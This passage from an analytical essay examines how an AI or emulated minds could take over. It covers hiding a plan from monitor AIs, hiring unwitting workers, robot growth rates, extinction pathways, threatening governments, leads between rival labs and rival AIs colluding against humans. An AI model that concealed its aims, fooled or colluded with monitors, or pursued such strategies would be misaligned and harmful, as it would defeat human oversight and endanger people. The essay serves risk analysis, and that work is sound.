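Most of the preparation is also public. People can see the factories and robots and believe they were built to benefit humans, so the AI has to hide only its purpose and its final weapon. This plot is easier to hide than an army in the desert, because the workers cannot betray a plan they know nothing about. But it must also escape detection by other AI systems. In the story, the older AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or cooperating with it. If even one capable and honest AI were monitoring it, Agent-5 would find it hard to hide its plan for two years.

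An AI could avoid some of the delays because people already know how to make many dangerous things and have already built others. It might need access to these more than it needs new inventions. Luuk accepts that in this case his argument about experiments no longer applies, and that everything depends on how quickly the AI can gain control. However, written descriptions of experiments tend to leave out some small detail that matters, and the people who know it usually work in laboratories.

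The quickest way for an AI to get physical work done is to hire people, since billions of them can already do it and most would not need to know what the work was for. Emulated humans could hire people just as easily, and might be better at it because they have been employees themselves. But the more a plan relies on hired people, the less its organiser gains from thinking quickly, because those people work at human speed.

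### How fast robots could multiply

With enough robots, an AI would no longer need people to do physical work. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the world's factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. In *AI 2027*, the zones reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about 22 times that rate. Most of today's industrial robots are also arms fixed to a factory floor, so they can weld a car door but could not go to a power station and repair it.

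Once robots build robots, the time they need to reach a given number is

time = doubling time × log₂(final number / starting number)

Nobody knows how many robots it would take to keep chip production, electricity supply, mining and transport running without people. Suppose it takes 300 million, starting from 12 million, a year's output at the scenario's rate. Reaching that number would require a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss all the doubling times in the table except three months, which is added for comparison.

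| Doubling time | Reference point | Time to reach 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | The present world economy | 93 years |
| 1 year | A car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year | 4.6 years |
| 3 months | None | 14 months |
| 3 weeks | Fast-breeding plants and insects | 14 weeks |

Whether machines could replace human labour quickly depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it differ by a factor of several hundred. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that the zones would double in about a year if they were self-contained, but faster because they can trade with the rest of the economy.

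The car factory comparison makes doubling look too easy, because the factory makes only cars. To double itself, it would have to make another car factory, along with the steel, chips and machine tools that it now buys from thousands of suppliers. An economy can double only as fast as its slowest essential part. Physics allows quick doubling, since plants and insects reproduce everything they are made of. But nobody knows how to build an industry that works the way they do, and designing one would need the kind of new physical knowledge that takes experiments to acquire.

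Converting existing factories can make early growth in robot production much faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the Second World War, when car makers switched to making planes and tanks. The world's vehicle industry is enormous, and a robot uses far less metal than a car. But once all the suitable factories have switched, further growth requires new ones, and the doubling time probably lengthens again unless the designs have improved greatly. A first burst of robot production is therefore more plausible than steady doubling over the next few years.

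An AI might not have to build the robots itself. RAND, an American research organisation, warns of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If companies and households buy large numbers of capable robots for ordinary reasons, whoever controls their software could acquire a workforce overnight. The years of building robots would then be over before the takeover began, funded by the people who bought them. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many of the robots can do general work and how easily their owners can switch them off.

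Emulated humans would get much less out of a robot workforce than de novo AI would. They would have the advantage of already knowing how to use hands, but a robot's motors can't keep up with a fast mind, so a fast emulation driving one robot would spend most of its time waiting. A million robots with one emulation each would need about 20 billion chips at the earlier estimate of 20,000 per emulation, or 500 times the world's stock. Even if every emulation ran at five times human speed and drove five robots in turn, the million robots would still need 100 times the world's stock. De novo AI could probably drive a robot with a model much smaller than the leading ones.

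### Causing a catastrophe and staying in control afterwards

Kaveh's essay is about extinction, but a takeover need not kill anyone. A 2025 RAND study helps separate what each would require. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, setting aside whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

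The hypothesis held for nuclear war. The team concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a combination of engineered diseases, or the production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, could in principle kill everyone. Either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

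Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction its aim, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. It would need this last ability because it would still have to kill scattered survivors after society began to collapse.

A takeover is easier than extinction in that it can leave survivors. Eight hundred thousand people scattered over the planet could not retake it from a well-defended robot industry. But a takeover is also harder, because whoever takes over has to keep something running. An AI that wrecked human society before it had its own industry would soon lose its electricity, and its chips would wear out with nobody to replace them. If a tenth of them failed every year, half would be gone in under seven years,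 even with perfect power and cooling. Emulated humans would be even more vulnerable, because each needs thousands of chips working in sync.

The ability to cause a catastrophe could therefore arrive years before the ability to rule without people. An AI with only the first ability could gain a kind of control by threatening governments. But Vermeer's fourth condition would limit that control, since carrying out the worst threat would destroy the AI too. An AI whose aims did not include its own survival might not be deterred, and could do terrible harm without taking over in the sense used here.

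A system that still depends on people could instead rule through them, as Cortés at first ruled through the captive Aztec emperor. It would need officials, officers and managers who followed its advice, but no robots or new science. If such people were already used to following its advice, it might assemble enough of them within months. Fast emulated humans could attempt the same. This control would be reversible as long as enough of the people involved could discover what was happening, agree among themselves and stop obeying. In *AI 2027*, that remains possible until there are enough robots for the AI to do without human cooperation, and until then the AI makes sure people have no reason to investigate.

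## Getting ahead of rivals

The fourth premise of the argument for a quick takeover is that no rival stops the system. Even a united population of fast minds with its own robots could fail if other companies or governments had systems nearly as good. The value of a lead depends on both its length and the pace of progress, so a lead of a few months can be trivial or decisive.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

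Suppose that a leader and a follower both double their capability every D months, and that the follower is L months behind. The leader has then had L/D more doublings, so

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

"Capability" can be anything measured in amounts, such as the engineering work a project can do in a month.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
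|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead is like having seven engineers for every five of a rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 for every one if it doubles every month.

A leader may also face several followers at once. With a lead of L and a doubling time of D, it is 2^(L/D) times as capable as each follower, so it outweighs *n* equal followers who join forces only if L is longer than D × log₂(n). Against four followers, the lead must exceed two doubling times, which is two years if capability doubles yearly and two months if it doubles monthly. This calculation adds the followers' capabilities together, which makes sense for quantities of work but less sense for the quality of thinking.

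The formula holds only if the follower goes through the same stages as the leader at the same pace. Theft can end a lead overnight, especially in de novo AI, because a model is far easier to copy than an emulation. Leaks erode a lead more slowly, but an engineer who changes jobs can save her new employer months of failed experiments. A rich follower can also catch up by buying more chips. If its software is half as efficient as the leader's but it has three times as many chips, it does one and a half times as much work. A government might also seize the leading project and take over its lead.

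The follower also benefits when growth slows. If both projects are approaching the same ceiling, the follower reaches it L months after the leader and the ratio returns to 1, so the leader has only those L months to use its advantage. But the ratio can grow faster than the formula predicts. If the leader's AI speeds up its research, so that the leader doubles every two months and the follower every three, the leader gains an extra factor of four in a year.

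### Leads in ideas and leads in months

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull decisively ahead even if AI progressed continuously, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution. He was responding to the view that trade and theft will spread the technology, some rival will always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions will form against whoever is ahead.

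He restated his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He guesses that since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year lead in technology has been enough to dominate the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are reasonably common.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in this. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and the follower discovers 100 ideas a year. The follower needs three years to catch up, but less than four months if everyone's research becomes ten times as fast.

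He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The lead formula describes this case. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks greatly. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

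Shared progress shortens the lead, L, along with the doubling time, D. If a six-month lead shrinks to two weeks while the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, L/D is still one half, and the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Faster progress therefore makes a lead decisive only if the leader produces much of the speedup itself and doesn't share it.

Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano accepts that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that the company wouldn't have to fight the American government, because it could use its technology to lobby and take over the government from inside. A reader adds that spying and leaks depend partly on people,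 who won't speed up as much as the research does. Kokotajlo agrees that this favours the leader, but doesn't know whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

### Hanson's race between emulation projects

In 2008 Hanson worked through a race to build the first emulations, in a scenario called "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden surge in an AI's power). The scenario assumes that emulation arrives before any other form of human-level AI.

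The race begins with investors, because exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most people's wages would be worth trillions of dollars. But nobody would risk a trillion on a 1% chance of success, because too many people who seem clever make crazy claims. Once such an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within ten years, and the others would learn from those failures.

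In Hanson's scenario, one project eventually produces an emulation that is plainly sane and cooperative, though perhaps very expensive to run. The news brings enormous investment to its competitors. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so most rivals would already be using similar methods. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The projects then compete to make emulations cheaper, and one starts selling emulated labour once that labour costs much less than the wages in some profession whose members are willing to be scanned. This may not be the project that made the first emulation. A third project might be the first to make emulations really cheap, because that depends on thousands of small improvements and on good relations with suppliers and regulators.

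Finally, emulations spread through the economy. Their owners put the fastest ones to work on the most valuable problems, such as better chips and cheaper emulations. Growth speeds up and then settles at a new rate, as it did after farming and industry arrived. The leader's shareholders might become far richer than Bill Gates, and the leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once did. But Hanson couldn't see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over unless there were a powerful cartel or a strong world government. He thinks humans left chimpanzees far behind mainly because our discoveries could hardly leak to them, whereas discoveries leak between human projects all the time.

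### The dispute between Shulman and Hanson

Shulman replied that copying is an easy way to build a cartel. A project could scan a few clever people who share an ideology and turn them into millions of experts who at first have exactly the same aims. These copies could buy much of the world's hardware, run at high speed, and make deals with governments everywhere.

He also described a national version, in which a country that controls a large share of the world's computers scans only people it trusts and tests their copies exhaustively for loyalty. It puts some copies in charge of military robots and has others watch the population, so nobody inside the country can rebel. Foreign powers can't attack without starting a nuclear war. Meanwhile, billions of person-years of research produce new industry within days, and the country extends its control to the rest of the planet.

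Hanson thought this sounded paranoid. He said that war is rare and becoming rarer, and that Shulman was assuming everyone would expect a total war and therefore fight one. He expected firms and nations to adopt emulations because they were profitable, as they would any cheaper technology. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war, cheap labour is useful for nearly everything, and Hanson saw no reason why it should be more winner-take-all than other technologies that undercut competitors. He also doubted that copies would be so loyal, since even twins fight and a project seeking profit would scan sane people who could earn high wages.

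Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the matter would leave such a firm in private hands. He thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Peace is profitable when other people's labour is worth taxing or trading for, but emulations would drive the value of human labour below the cost of keeping a person alive. He didn't think war was inevitable. Rivals could resolve an unstable arms race through treaties backed by inspection, which he preferred, or by trusting the motives of whoever was ahead.

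Shulman's argument requires the leader to turn its advantage into security before others catch up, which Hanson estimates would take about a year. Shulman imagined emulations running thousands or millions of times faster than people, which could do many lifetimes of work in that time. At the fivefold speedup possible on present hardware, they could do five years of work, which is hardly enough to rebuild a country's industry and disarm every other nuclear power. His argument also requires the copies to stay united, which is plausible if a state deletes them before they can change their minds.

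Hanson's view depends on knowledge leaking quickly enough that leads shorten as growth accelerates, as Kokotajlo later argued they do when progress is shared. Hanson later estimated that an emulation economy would double every month. If a one-year lead survived into such an economy, the leader would be 4,096 times as capable as the follower, and it would be hard to deny that it could take over. Hanson also has to assume that governments will mostly leave trade alone. I suspect this is his weaker assumption, since even a state that isn't paranoid might want control over a technology that could replace most of its workers and soldiers.

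### How close AI developers are in late 2026

The race to build de novo AI has so far looked more like Hanson's scenario than Shulman's. Several companies sell similar products, investors have put large sums into all of them, and no government has seized any of them. The best models from the two leading American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, score about the same on Epoch's index, though Anthropic's did better on Epoch's own work.

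Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough chips can run them, are a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open-weight models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out, with no clear trend.

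Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the lead formula to the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It puts the lag of open models at about 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed ones at 5.5 months, so the ratio is

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. This advantage is useful in business but far smaller than what taking over the world would require.

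How far open models lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in hacking and computer security, which matter more for a takeover. In Mozilla's comparison, the open model Kimi K3 led at building websites and nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer by typed commands. In professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, so experts would prefer Kimi K3's work about 37% of the time. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones.

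All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The system most likely to attempt a takeover might be one of these private models, and its lead over what the public can use would include the months before its release. If a laboratory used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open models took another three months to match it, the full lead would be seven months.

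With a doubling time of 5.5 months, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 2.4. If the doubling time fell to one month and rivals didn't share in the speedup, the same lead would be a factor of 128. So the closeness of today's competitors is good evidence that no one has a decisive lead now, but weaker evidence about what would happen during an intelligence explosion. Even a rival that matched the leading model's ability might not have the chips to run as many copies.

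### Copying a rival through its answers

Developers disagree about how much of the followers' progress is their own. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train a weaker "student" on the results. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. In one 2024 example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

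In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) calls the practice the core of these companies' strategy and says that it significantly shortens their development times. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is legal in itself, though American companies' terms restrict it, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are in turn building products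 on Chinese open models.

If distillation is the main cause, the lag should grow once American companies manage to block it, but if the followers' own engineering matters as much, the lag should change little. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it works only on models that outsiders can query. A laboratory that kept its best model private would be safe from distillation, but it could still lose secrets through theft or staff leaks, and it would give up the revenue from selling that model. Hanson expected this revenue to be irresistible, though an AI that controlled its own laboratory might find it easier to give up.

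Distillation would be less of a threat to an emulation project. A rival could train a model to imitate an emulated lawyer's letters, but would learn little from them about how to scan a brain or run the emulation.

### What rival AIs might do

A close rival protects people only if it acts against the front-runner. It might do so because it obeys its owners' orders, or because its training has made it care what happens to people. An ambitious AI might also resist, since another system's takeover would prevent its own. Some current models report problems unprompted, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

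A rival might instead do nothing. Its owners may not have asked it to watch for a takeover, or it may be working on something else and not notice one. It may also recognise the attempt too late, and a system half as capable as the attacker might need more time to plan a response than it has.

The third possibility is a bargain among the AIs. Kokotajlo, replying to a reader of his review, describes powerful AI systems joining a new coalition "in which AIs call the shots instead of humans", much as factions join to overthrow a government. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs make such a deal. Suppose five equal AIs think a joint takeover has a 50% chance of success and would divide the proceeds equally. Each expects a tenth of the total. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would do better to accept any guaranteed share from humans larger than a tenth, while one with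 modest aims might settle for much less. But the AI would have to be able to believe the humans' promise, and a bargain among the AIs would require them to trust one another without courts to enforce it.

Similarity may make such trust easier, as it did for most models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments. Distillation might therefore both help and harm safety. It brings followers closer to the leader in ability, so they could better resist the leader, but it may also make them more like the leader, so they could more easily reach an agreement with it.

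Rival emulations would probably include more defenders than rival de novo AIs would. Copies of different people would have different loyalties, and many would have living relatives to protect. The police would also find it easier to guess which emulations might conspire, because people have long experience of human alliances. This protection would be much weaker if one government or company chose everyone who was scanned.

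### Living on investments in an emulation economy

Digital minds could also gain control by doing nearly all the work, without a coup. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations replace humans in most jobs and output may double every few weeks. Humans own the companies, land and patents that this economy grew from, so he expects them to live comfortably on their investments, like retirees.

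Bryan Caplan, another economist, criticised the book in Econlib (2016), objecting first to its growth rate. Hanson cites a 3D printer that could make about half its own parts in three days, and infers that manufacturing equipment could copy itself in weeks or months. He also notes that earlier jumps in growth, if repeated, would give the economy a doubling time of a week to a month. Caplan replied that planning laws, scarce materials and many other bottlenecks would prevent such rapid growth, and said in a later Econlib post that the world economy will never double even in a year. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could remove. Caplan is persuasive about the first few years, when emulations would still depend on existing factories and laws, but his claim that the economy will never double in a year is far harder to defend.

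Caplan also thinks Hanson exaggerates when he calls humans "marginalized". If subsistence farmers owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, because they would be rich and ultimately in charge. Hanson answered a similar point from a reader by asking how much control shareholders have over public companies. Owners who can't understand what their managers are doing can dismiss them only if someone else can do the job, and in an emulation economy the replacements would also be emulations.

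Humans can also grow richer while losing control. Suppose they own everything at first and the economy doubles every month, but they spend part of their returns, so their wealth multiplies by only 1.9 each month. After a year they are about 2,200 times richer but own only 54% of the economy, and after five years they own less than 5%, though they are richer still.

Humans could lose their property more suddenly. Hanson thinks emulations would hesitate to take it, because they would rely on the same laws and markets, have friends among the humans, and expect to retire themselves. Caplan answers with arithmetic. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and *g* generations pass in a calendar year, then

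chance per calendar year = 1 − 0.995^g

With a hundred generations a year, the chance is about 40% a year. That requires running at 3,000 times human speed if a generation lasts thirty subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed the chance is about 15% a year, and at five times it is less than 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the danger depends on how much time the emulations live through. Speed would matter less if the danger came mainly from outside events, such as wars between human governments.

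Caplan thinks owners would copy the humblest and most hardworking people they could find, and that these emulations would leave humans in charge. He objects that Hanson's book is inconsistent, because emulations as human as it describes would be dangerous, and if they are docile instead, much of what it says about their social lives is wrong.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic, arguing that such clever emulations would find a way to take all the humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. Cleverness alone does not show that they would take it, since many clever people today do not steal from their neighbours. But the humans in this economy would have no work to withhold, so their income as owners would depend entirely on others' respect for the law.

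Many humans would have no investments. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom expects that where machines can cheaply replace people, wages will fall to about the price of the machines, capital will earn all the income, and people without capital will depend on charity or redistribution. One reader pointed out that most people think everyone should have a vote, nearly everyone may have children, and nobody should be able to buy an election. These principles conflict if emulations are citizens and can pay to copy themselves, because a rich emulation can then pay for a million new voters.

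### Losing influence without a coup

De novo AI could displace people in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe. This would require only that present trends and incentives continue, without any single breakthrough or openly hostile AI. A company that lets AI make its decisions may do better than one that waits for people to approve them. A government that raises its taxes from machines needs its citizens' work less and may have less reason to listen to them.

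*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption and that people will go on handing over decisions after they see the effects. People could in principle stop at any time, which makes this path less certain than a military defeat. But stopping requires agreement, because any company or country that stops alone falls behind the others.

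In Hanson's economy, there has been no takeover as long as humans can still sell their shares, change the laws and expect the emulations to comply. If the emulations together refused and nobody could force them to comply, that would be a takeover. With the economy doubling every month, it might come within a year or two of the first cheap emulations. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. If thousands of competing AIs run the world and none is in charge, humans have lost control without any other party gaining it. That is not a takeover in the sense used here, though it could be just as permanent. The presence of rivals would not prevent it, because competition between them drives it.
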